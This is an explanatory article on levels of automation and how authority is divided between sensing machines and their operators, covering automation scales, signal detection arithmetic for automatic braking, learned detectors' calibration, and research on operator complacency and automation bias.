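# Levels of automation and human authority over what AI systems perceive

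## What does it mean to divide authority between a sensing machine and its operator?

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, defined automation in its 2003 design standard as a device independently performing a function that a human formerly carried out. Some automated machines sense their surroundings and report what is there, including collision-avoidance equipment in airliners, image-reading software in hospitals, automatic brakes in cars and target recognition in weapons. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, use the term "operator" for the pilot, radiologist, driver or soldier who usually works alongside such a machine. Since at least 1951, when Paul Fitts and colleagues listed what machines do better and what people do better, researchers have looked for a principled way to split the work between the two. Authority, which is narrower than work, is the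 power to decide what happens, including the power to overrule the other party.

A delivery van might have a camera behind the windscreen and software that detects people. When the software detects a pedestrian in the van's path, the same sensing could lead to several different responses. The software could only draw a box round the figure on a screen, or it could sound a buzzer or display the word "brake". It could apply the brakes when the driver presses a button, apply them after one second unless the driver cancels, or apply them at once but release them if the driver presses hard on the accelerator. It could also stop the van whatever the driver does.

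The box, the buzzer and the word "brake" are advisories, which inform the operator or recommend an action but leave the operator to act. An intervention is an action that the machine carries out itself based on what it has sensed. An override is an operator's act that cancels or replaces what the machine is doing, in this case by pressing the accelerator. The software can make two kinds of error. A miss is a pedestrian it fails to report, and a false alarm is a report of a pedestrian who is not there, perhaps a shadow or a face on the back of a bus. A false alarm causes only a needless glance if the machine just advises the driver, but it causes an emergency stop in traffic if the machine brakes and allows no override.

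### Ten levels, then four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced the best-known scale of such arrangements in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. The scale has ten levels, from wholly manual to wholly automatic. Its wording varies between sources. The middle column below follows the wording in the FAA standard, and the right-hand column applies each level to the van.

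| Level | The machine's part | In the van |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The driver watches the road alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions | The screen lists braking, steering left, steering right and carrying on |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | The screen lists braking and steering left |
| 4 | Suggests one action | The screen shows "brake" |
| 5 | Acts if the operator approves | The van brakes when the driver presses a button |
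| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts | The van brakes after one second unless the driver cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | The van brakes, then shows a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | The van brakes, and the driver can look up the reason |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if the system finds it necessary | The van brakes, and shows a message only after a hard stop |
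| 10 | Acts without human intervention | The van brakes, with no message and no part for the driver |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for authority. Up to level 5, the system cannot act without the driver's consent, while at level 6 it acts unless the driver objects. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the driver learns afterwards, so that part of the scale ranks how much information the driver gets and has little bearing on who controls the brakes. The wording of level 7 also leaves unclear whether the driver can release the brakes once the system has applied them.

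The scale has a bigger gap at the bottom. It covers choosing and carrying out actions, and has no level for perception. A camera that draws a box around a pedestrian but proposes no action does more than level 1 and less than level 2.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, filled the gap by splitting a task into four stages, each with its own range from fully manual to fully automatic. In the van they look like this:

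- *Information acquisition* is the gathering of raw data. At a low level the driver looks out of the window, and at a high level the camera sets its own exposure and scans the whole road.
- *Information analysis* turns the data into an account of the situation. Software classifies a patch of the image as a person, estimates the distance and predicts whether the paths will cross.
- *Decision and action selection* is the choice between braking, steering and carrying on. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels fit best here.
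- *Action implementation* is the physical execution, by the driver's foot or by a hydraulic pump.

A stage of automation is the part of the task that the machine does, and a level of automation is how much of that stage it does without the human. Researchers also combine the two into a single ranking, the degree of automation, which is higher for later stages and higher levels. They have tested whether operators handle machine failures worse when the degree of automation is high.

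The level of automation at one stage does not determine the level at the next, and ship designers already make use of this. A table in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) sets out, stage by stage, the scheme of Bureau Veritas, a body that certifies ships. Sensing and analysis are fully automatic in both degree A1 and degree A2. In A1, the system suggests actions, but a human makes every decision and starts every action. In A2, the system also starts the action, but a human must confirm the decision first.

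A designer can automate detection completely and leave the decision completely manual, because a decision depends on more than the detection contains. The system may detect a person standing ten metres ahead, but whether to brake hard, brake gently or steer also depends on the lorry behind, the load in the back and how bad each outcome would be. The separation is less complete in practice. If the software hides every detection it rates as doubtful, and the driver relies on the screen, a setting in the analysis stage has already removed some decisions from the driver.

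The 2000 paper also gives a procedure for choosing the levels. The designer picks a trial level for one stage and first evaluates how it would affect human performance. These primary criteria include mental workload, situation awareness (the operator's current knowledge of what is happening and what will happen next), complacency and loss of skill. If the level does badly on them, the designer changes it and evaluates it again. Once a level does well enough, the designer applies the secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the harm that could result from the decisions and actions that follow from it, and adjusts the level again if necessary. The designer then repeats the procedure for the next stage.

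Suppose that automatic analysis in the van lightens the driver's load without drawing the driver's eyes off the road. It then passes the first test, the effect on the driver, at a high level of automation. Automatic braking might pass that test too, but then be moved to a lower level because the software too often mistakes shadows for people and a needless stop on a fast road can kill. The effect on the driver comes first because a designer who began with reliability could automate anything that works most of the time and discover that effect only later. But the procedure has no weights or formula for deciding how much lost skill is worth how much saved workload.

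The FAA standard advises that, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4. It also advises that users always have a means of override, unless they have too little time to decide. These two pieces of advice conflict in the case of the van. Braking for a pedestrian is risky and the reading may be uncertain, so the machine should only suggest it. But at 30 kilometres an hour the van covers ten metres in 1.2 seconds, which may be too little time for the operator to act on a suggestion.

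### Authority, ability and responsibility

Levels and stages of automation do not fully describe authority. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, observed that Sheridan's levels describe how human and machine relate to each other but omit the task the machine is doing. He treated authority, the breadth of the task and the resources that come with it as separate dimensions. A travel agent told to "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" has a broader task than one told to book a particular flight, but may have less authority if every booking needs a signature.

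Miller distinguished seven relations between a supervisor and a subordinate:

1. *Full*: the subordinate decides and acts, and need not even report.
2. *Inform*: the same, with a duty to report. The supervisor cannot override.
3. *Override*: the subordinate goes ahead unless the supervisor steps in.
4. *Approval*: the subordinate makes the plan and may not start until the supervisor agrees.
5. *Recommend*: the subordinate proposes, and the supervisor decides both what to do and who does it.
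6. *Monitor*: the supervisor plans and acts, and the subordinate only offers criticism.
7. *None*: the supervisor delegates nothing.

This clears up the ambiguity at level 7 of the older scale, since a machine that must report and a machine that the operator can stop now fall under separate headings. Miller warned that in the override relation, the supervisor may step in too late or may destabilise the system by stepping in. He also let the relation vary within one mission. A drone might need approval to take off, have full authority over its route to the target and only recommend when to take the photograph. He left open which party is the supervisor. It is usually the human, but when a van brakes and ignores the accelerator, it is the machine, at least for those few seconds.

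Authority is easy to confuse with ability and responsibility. Ability is the capacity to do the job well, which includes noticing the pedestrian, understanding the situation and acting in time. Responsibility is having to answer for the outcome. A driver with a foot on the pedal has the authority to brake, but lacks the ability to brake for a pedestrian if the software missed them and the driver, watching the screen, never saw them. If the van hits that pedestrian, the driver may well still be responsible.

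Designers often allow mismatches between an operator's responsibility, authority and ability. The FAA standard requires the user to stay in command because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail. According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett sees a gap between responsibility and authority in current American flight rules, which hold the pilot in command legally responsible for the flight however much of it is automated. Operators' ability can also decline. The Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, describes operators of increasingly powerful systems who become further removed from the core work of flying but must still recognise when to step in. As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* described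 a growing class of jobs that give operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### The driving levels

The most familiar scale of automation is the one for cars from SAE, the American society of automotive engineers. It has six levels, and the practical difference between them is who has to watch the road. The summary below draws on the National Academies.

| SAE level | What the car does | Who watches the road |
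|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Warns at most | The driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed in limited situations | The driver, who must stay fully alert |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving under certain conditions | The car, with a driver ready to take over when it reaches its limits |
| 4, high automation | Does all the driving within set areas and conditions | The car |
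| 5, full automation | Does all the driving everywhere | The car |

The driver monitors the road at level 2, and the car takes over that job at level 3. The two levels can feel much the same to the driver because the car steers itself in both.

The van's automatic brake has no clear place in the table. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* points out that the 2016 edition of the SAE standard excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though braking and steering are the functions that its levels classify. But the National Academies' summary puts emergency braking under level 1. The standard that people use to discuss the subject therefore excludes one of the most common cases of a car acting on what it has sensed, against or ahead of its driver.

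### The dispute over level scales

This omission is one of many complaints about levels of automation. Kaliardos (2022), writing from inside the FAA, objects in *Enough Fluff* that a single scale hides the detail that safety depends on. He counts three driving functions behind the SAE levels (speed, steering, and detecting and responding to objects). Each has a normal and a fallback mode, each mode may or may not include a check that conditions are suitable, and each function can be divided into deciding and acting. That makes 24 functional states, without considering which of them the human handles, and SAE compresses them into six levels. An aircraft potentially has hundreds of functions, so in his view there is no simple way to state its automation level.

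Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report to the FAA on several airlines that had written strict levels of automation into their cockpit policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director separately and in almost any combination, and the airlines found in service that these combinations did not fall into ordered levels. They rewrote the policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination. Drilling engineers reached a similar conclusion. At a 2014 workshop, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger, whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on the levels, asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody did.

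Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the assumption that every gain in automation is a loss in human control. He treats the two as separate axes and asks designers to aim for high levels of both. A surgical robot, for example, automates a great deal and gives the surgeon finer control of the blade. This approach works for a whole product used over an hour but less well for a single act, because when the driver presses the accelerator and the software commands braking, only one command can take effect. Shneiderman more or less concedes this by classifying airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers as high in automation and low in human control, on the ground that a human has no time to intervene.

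He also objects that the scales make full automation look like the goal, and that the four stages did not change this. That criticism applies more to how people use the levels than to the 2000 paper, which set out criteria for stopping short of full automation. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan as being surprised at how seriously people had taken the published descriptions. Some regulators have since stopped treating full automation as the goal. Head (2025) reported in The Air Current that the FAA's planned framework for automated aircraft does not assume that the industry should work towards full autonomy in every case.

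The hardest argument about levels of automation is over prediction. David Kaber of North Carolina State University wrote the opening paper in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he went through the criticisms of the levels, including that designers should not use some of them at all. Jamieson and Skraaning report that he still wants to keep the levels, because they are handy and designers have nothing better, and that he wants finer-grained models backed by more data.

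Jamieson and Skraaning reject both reasons. They argue that a model that predicts badly is not useful in safety-critical design, and that the lack of a replacement is not evidence for a theory. After 65 years, they suspect that the concepts are at fault rather than the data. They add that the focus on levels crowds out other questions. When they worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or a single one, and whether one crew member should handle the communication or the whole crew should hear it. The research on levels had no useful guidance on either question.

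In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the four-stage model, which he proposed with two co-authors. He holds that the underlying idea is a trade-off that comes with the degree of automation, and that designers can simplify or elaborate the model to meet some of Kaber's concerns. This modest claim does not address Jamieson and Skraaning's main point that results from students on laboratory tasks may not carry over to a control room.

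The critics' case is strong against rating a whole vehicle with one number and against forecasting an operator's performance from that number. It is much weaker against the stages. Kaliardos himself considers it reasonable to describe automation by at least the function and whether a human or a machine performs it, and he accepts that categories have helped to structure research. He worries about their use as rules. A 2022 advisory committee on drones appeared to recommend that a coarse automation level for the whole aircraft should determine the required pilot qualifications and equipment. Two aircraft with the same level could then fall under the same requirements, even though the pilot can overrule the collision-avoidance software in only one of them.

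## When is a detection good enough to act on?

A pilot who can overrule the collision-avoidance software still has to judge when its reading is wrong, and a designer who removes the override has to make that judgement in advance for every flight. Both have to decide without being certain. Acting on a detection makes sense if it does less harm on average than ignoring the detection or handing it to the operator. Whether it does depends on the machine's error rates, how common the hazard is and how much harm each kind of error does.

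Signal detection theory deals with the error rates. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to measure how well electronic receivers picked radio signals out of noise, and psychologists soon applied it to human observers. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock point out in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (2000) that it can describe a person, a machine or the two working together, so all three can be compared on the same scale.

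### Sensitivity and threshold

In the theory's standard form, the hazard is either present or absent at any given moment, and the detector outputs yes or no, which gives four possible outcomes. When the hazard is present, a yes is a hit and a no is a miss. When it is absent, a yes is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of hazards that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of hazard-free moments that do. These two rates describe the detector completely, because the miss rate is 1 minus the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate is 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

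Suppose the delivery van's software scores each camera image by how much something in it resembles a pedestrian. Images with a pedestrian score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of images without one, since a person in a dark coat at dusk may score low and a tall litter bin may score high. The software raises an alarm whenever the score passes a threshold the designer chose.

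Sensitivity is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the two rates are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. In a sample calculation by Parasuraman and colleagues, a hit rate of 77.3% and a false-alarm rate of 23.6% give a d′ of 1.47. A much better detector, with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, has a d′ of about 5.4.

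Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other without changing sensitivity. The table below shows the better detector at three thresholds, on a road where a hazard is present in 1 of 10,000 moments.

| Threshold | Hazards missed | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 0.0018% | 84% |
| Middle | 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Low | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |

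To cut misses from 1% to 0.1%, the designer has to accept ten times as many false alarms. Reducing both at once takes a better sensor or better software.

### Why most alarms are false

The last column of the table is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. It is the number that matters to a driver who has just heard a buzzer, and it can be very low even when the detector is excellent. Suppose a million moments on the road include 100 with hazards. At the middle threshold, 99 of those set off an alarm. The other 999,900 are safe, but 0.1% of them, about 1,000, set off an alarm too. So 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms are true, or 9%. If a moment lasts one second, the driver gets a false alarm about every 17 minutes and a true one about every three hours.

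The general formula is Bayes' rule, with the base rate standing for how often the hazard is present at all:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Hansman's MIT lecture slides, *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, also give the rule in terms of odds, which makes the role of the base rate easier to see. The odds of a hazard after an alarm are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate. In the example, that ratio is 990, but the odds started at 9,999 to 1 against a hazard, so after an alarm they are still about 10 to 1 against.

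*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this reasoning to cars. By then, manufacturers had cheap, reliable radars and good algorithms for particular types of crash, such as rear-end collisions. The paper argued that even a system with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate would produce mostly false warnings, because collisions are so rare. Experience with other technologies had shown that drivers dislike false warnings. Better engineering can raise the positive predictive value, but the false-alarm rate has to fall to about the base rate before even half the alarms are true.

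### Ignoring, advising or acting

An alarm that is true 9% of the time may still be worth acting on if the hazard is bad enough. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a way to weigh such trade-offs when deciding whether a human or a machine should detect failures. The designer estimates how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how likely a failure is, and how much good or harm each right or wrong decision would do. The designer then assigns the job to whichever has the higher expected value.

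If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost per moment is:

base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an unprevented hazard does 100 units of harm and a needless intervention does 5. Over a million moments, the van's software at the middle threshold misses one hazard and brakes needlessly about 1,000 times, for a total of about 5,100 units. Suppose a driver working alone misses ten hazards but brakes needlessly only ten times, for a total of 1,050. The driver should stay in charge of braking, even though the software misses far fewer pedestrians.

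The driver and the software can also work together, and Sheridan and Parasuraman note that their method can compare different modes of automation. The same arithmetic can be used to decide whether the van should brake after an alarm. If it doesn't brake, the expected loss is 9% of 100, or 9.0. If it brakes automatically, it avoids the true hazards but brakes needlessly on the other 91% of alarms, so the expected loss is 91% of 5, or 4.55.

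The expected loss from advising depends on how the driver responds to alarms. If the driver fails to act in time on a true alarm with probability m, and obeys one false alarm in ten, the expected loss is 9m + 0.455.

| Response to one alarm | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 9.0 |
| Brake automatically | 4.55 |
| Advise a driver with m = 0.2 | 2.26 |
| Advise a driver with m = 0.7 | 6.76 |

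Advising is best for the driver who fails one time in five, and automatic braking is best for the driver who fails seven times in ten. The two responses are equally good when m is about 0.45. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) argued that qualitative discussion cannot settle who should have authority, and that mathematical models, simulations and experiments are needed. The example supports this, because a rule that the human always has the final say gives the wrong answer for the second driver, and a rule that the better detector should act gives the wrong answer for the first.

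Advising the driver can be better than braking automatically only because the driver can reject false alarms. A driver who obeyed every alarm would brake needlessly as often as the machine and would brake late for some true alarms, so advice could never beat automatic braking. A driver in thick fog is close to that position because they can see less than the sensor can detect.

The calculation assumes that timely braking always prevents a collision. If it prevented only 80% of collisions, whether the car or the driver started it, the tie would move up to about 0.57, because automatic braking would prevent fewer collisions and still cause as many needless stops. The calculation also assumes that asking the driver does no harm. If each warning caused 1 unit of harm through distraction, the tie would fall to about 0.34. How much harm to assign each outcome is partly a value judgement. If a collision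 is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, automatic braking beats ignoring the alarm once about 5% of alarms are true. Someone who assigned 20 units of harm to a needless stop on a motorway would want about 17%.

The base rate matters at least as much. If the hazard were present in 1 of 1,000 moments, half the alarms would be true and the tie would drop to 0.045, so the van should brake automatically with almost any driver. If it were present in 1 of 100,000, automatic braking would do about five times as much harm as ignoring the alarm. It may therefore be right to let the same detector brake the van outside a school but not on an empty country road.

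The comparison also holds the threshold fixed, but a designer can vary it. At the high threshold in the earlier table, 84% of alarms are true. Automatic braking then has an average loss of 0.8 per alarm, which is better than advice unless the driver fails less than 1% of the time. The software could warn at the middle threshold and brake only at the high one. But those figures come from the far tails of two bell curves, where real detectors may behave quite differently, so a designer would have to measure them on the road.

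### Where the driver's failure rate comes from

The time drivers have to respond limits how low m can be. Hansman's slides include an example by James Kuchar, also of MIT, in which the most common driver response time is 1.07 seconds. More than half of drivers take longer than that, because the distribution has a long tail of slow responses. A warning that comes one second before braking has to begin would therefore produce an m above 0.5 even if every driver trusted it, and automatic braking would be the better choice in the van example. m is even higher for drivers who have stopped watching the road.

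An earlier warning lowers m, but Jones and Hansman (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describe a fundamental trade-off between giving the driver more time and alerting the driver unnecessarily. The further ahead the software has to predict, the more often the alert turns out to be unnecessary because the pedestrian stops at the kerb or the driver brakes anyway. Hansman adds that unnecessary alerts lead operators to distrust the system and respond late, which raises m again.

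In *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, Nadler, Young and Fisher of the Volpe Center calculated the cost of pedestrian warnings for city buses. They used a hypothetical route on which a bus meets ten real threats every 100 miles, and they priced a collision with a pedestrian at $2 million. They assumed that the bus hits a pedestrian in 0.1% of cases after a correct warning, 10% after a miss and 1% after a false alarm.

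| Warning threshold | Misses per 100 miles | False alarms per 100 miles | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 2 | $456,000 |
| Middle | 1 | 3 | $278,000 |
| Low | 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 |

The middle threshold has the lowest total cost, although it has neither the fewest misses nor the fewest false alarms. Nadler and colleagues caution against relying on this result, because they held the three collision probabilities constant when these should be expected to vary. A bus driver who rarely gets a false alarm may come to rely on the system and watch less closely, which makes each miss more dangerous. The van example has the same weakness. A designer who measures m at one threshold cannot assume it will be the same at another.

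### What counts as a false alarm

Drivers do not experience warnings as just true or false. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee separated false alarms, which seem random to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which occur when the software classifies a situation as hazardous but the driver does not consider it so. For example, a buzzer triggered by a shadow is a false alarm, while one triggered by a pedestrian who walks towards the road and then stops is an unnecessary alarm, and the driver can see what triggered it.

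The distinction between unnecessary and false alarms affects how drivers respond. Nadler and colleagues report that in Lees and Lee's driving simulator, drivers trusted a system that gave unnecessary alarms more than one that gave false alarms, and they slowed down more when there was a real risk of collision. Surveys of car owners show a similar pattern. In one, 43% of drivers had received forward-collision warnings when they saw no risk of a crash, but only 21% disliked the false or unnecessary warnings. Nadler and colleagues even count unnecessary warnings as hits. That is reasonable for an advisory system, where an unnecessary alarm may help the driver learn what the buzzer means, but it would be a mistake for automatic braking, which can make standing bus passengers fall whether or not the driver understands why the bus stopped.

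Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with the problem by giving each event a value between 0 and 1 for how far it counts as a signal, instead of treating a hazard as simply present or absent. In their air traffic control example, two aircraft are in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But a controller with many climbing and descending aircraft may treat a separation of 8 miles as urgent, while 6 miles in level cruise may cause no concern. If a pedestrian leaning off the kerb rates 0.6 and the van brakes, the stop counts as 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a false alarm. This describes the situation better, but somebody still has to choose the function that assigns the 0.6, and a response such as braking is usually all or nothing.

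Sometimes even a correct detection is not worth reporting. In the airliners Inagaki describes, if an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until a certain time, such as 25 seconds, has passed since it reached the speed at which the pilots must decide whether to continue. This is an inhibit, a design rule that switches an alert off under stated conditions. Even if the fire is real, a sudden alarm at that point could lead the pilots to abandon a take-off they can no longer safely stop. Hansman's slides give the serious consequences of a false alarm during take-off as the reason for suppressing the alerts.

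### When the detector has learned from examples

The calculations above require stable hit and false-alarm rates, which are easier to obtain for an oil-pressure sensor than for software trained on a large collection of images to recognise pedestrians.

Learned software usually attaches a confidence to each detection. That confidence is calibrated if the detections labelled 90% turn out to be true nine times in ten. A confidence that is calibrated on a test set can be badly wrong on the road, where the base rate may differ, so designers can't safely put it straight into the decision about whether to act. Suppose engineers calibrate the software on images half of which contain a pedestrian. A confidence of 99.9% then means the evidence favours a pedestrian by 999 to 1. On a road where only 1 image in 10,000 contains a pedestrian, the same evidence gives odds of 999 to 9,999, and the detection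 is true about 9% of the time. The software still tells people from shadows as well as it did before, but its confidence is based on the proportion of pedestrians in the calibration images.

Overconfidence of this kind leads designers to give the machine more authority. A designer who believed that half the alarms were true would calculate that automatic braking and a warning are equally good when the driver's failure rate, m, is 0.045, and would therefore choose automatic braking for a driver who fails one time in five. If only 9% of the alarms were true, the expected loss from automatic braking would be 4.55 per alarm, compared with 2.26 from a warning.

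Unfamiliar conditions change the error rates. If low winter sun multiplies the false-alarm rate by ten, only 1% of alarms are true, and automatic braking costs five times as much as ignoring the alarms. A fall in the hit rate is harder to notice, because an undetected pedestrian produces no alarm and so never enters a calculation of cost per alarm. According to Tan et al., when a system's reliability drops without warning, the operator has to infer the change from a few scattered errors while carrying on with the task.

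Designers try to prevent this by letting a function operate only in suitable conditions, but often the same kind of software has to recognise those conditions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. If the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver may let go where the car still needs steering by hand, even though nothing has broken. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, deals with malfunctions, so a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as built but perceive too poorly for the situation.

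In the paper, employees of the chip company Qualcomm applied both standards to unintended activation of the feature. Under the first, they put it in the lowest class, which has no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible for controlling the car. Under the second, they identified a hazard that could cause severe injury. They assumed that the remaining risk was too high and did not measure it, so the case is little evidence of how often such errors happen. The reasoning behind the first rating has a weak step, because it relies on the driver's legal responsibility even though the software's error would lead the driver to let go of the wheel.

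More testing helps only up to a point. In the van example, a million moments of driving contain about 100 hazards, and software with a 1% miss rate should miss about one of them. A tester who saw one miss could not rule out a true rate of 3%. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot justify very high levels of confidence. Engineers of critical computer-controlled systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands, and they rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works to show that they have met that target. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for learned software at present. They would rather trust the software as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler systems that check its behaviour. But a guard on a self-driving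 car also has to know where the other vehicles are, and a guard that can do this without learned perception of its own is hard to build.

A second observation is valuable only if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the van waits for a second camera frame before braking. If errors in the two frames were independent, the second detection would multiply the odds by 990 again, and 99% of double detections would be true. But a shadow that looks like a person in one frame usually looks like a person a fraction of a second later. If a false detection has a 90% chance of recurring in the next frame, the share of detections that are true rises only from 9% to about 10%. Misses persist in the same way, so if a pedestrian's clothing causes the software to miss them in one frame, it may keep missing them until the van hits them.

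Bloomfield and Rushby list diversity as one way to reduce the trust placed in any one perception system, and the same arithmetic shows why it helps. Adding a radar that fails for different reasons from the camera could come close to the 99%, but a second image-reading program trained on much the same pictures might add little more than the second frame did.

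## What happens to people who watch a machine that is usually right?

Like a second sensor, an operator who checks the machine adds little unless they look independently. Many designs that leave authority with a human assume that the operator will keep looking for hours, even though the machine is nearly always right. Experiments since the early 1990s have shown that people readily stop looking.

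### The jobs that automation leaves

Before much experimental evidence existed, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people are bad at watching automation and taking over when it fails. She wrote mainly about industrial plants. In her account, a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operators usually still have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, but automation removes the practice that would help them do both.

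An operator who takes over from a machine needs manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. This timing fades without use, so a veteran who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a novice, and may not know whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy handling. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator responding to a sudden failure has no such time. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

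Vigilance experiments have found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to an operator who never gets bored. Engineers install an automatic controller because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called monitoring such a controller an impossible task. How far that is true depends on the job. A driver can see whether a pedestrian is there, but a doctor cannot check software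 that finds a pattern too faint for anyone to see in a scan.

Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to any failure that develops within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. For slower failures, she suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides the fault until it is out of control. She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, might need the most spending on operator training.

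Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, accept Bainbridge's ironies of automation but object to treating the operator as an unreliable component. They argue that operators' flexibility fills the gap between how designers imagine work and how people do it. In one hospital study they cite, staff had to plug in, label, zero and rearrange the channels of a new monitor before every heart-bypass operation so that they could follow blood pressure at all, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker also cite the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that the pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down. Even a watchful operator cannot supervise a function that the manufacturer has not disclosed, so such accidents provide little evidence about complacency.

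### Complacency in the laboratory

Automation complacency means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. They tested 40 people in two experiments on a flight simulation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described an experiment of this design with 24 adults, including the detailed procedure, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*.

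Participants steered a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer drifted from its proper position. Normally the software lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drift and press a key. The researchers told participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also told them to focus on the other two tasks.

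For half the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9 out of 16. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. In the 1993 results, participants whose software varied in reliability detected an average of 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for those whose software was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

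The effect on the whole system was smaller because the software handled most faults itself. The software missed an average of 4.5 faults per block across both levels of reliability. An operator who catches 82% of those raises the share of all faults caught to about 95%, while one who catches 33% raises it to about 81%.

In the 1992 experiment, participants using software with constant reliability stopped checking it even when it missed nearly half of the faults. Whether it caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, these participants improved but never caught up with the others.

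When monitoring was the only task in the 1993 experiments, complacency disappeared and participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. This is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which she described for displays on which almost nothing happens. These participants had several failures to find in every session, whereas a pilot or plant operator may wait years for one.

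Bainbridge had already warned that operators would not trust a system designed to fail more often, which counts against making a machine less consistent on purpose in response to these results. Designers could instead hand the task back to people at intervals. In a separate 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated manual and automatic control every ten minutes and found no lasting loss of performance when people resumed a task. Automating one task also helped people with the others, although the benefit shrank with practice. But each automated task had only six participants, and ten minutes is far too short to test whether skill fades.

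### Following the machine into error

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people use a machine's advice and distinguished two kinds of error that together make up automation bias. In errors of omission, the operator overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it, while in errors of commission, the operator acts on a wrong report or recommendation.

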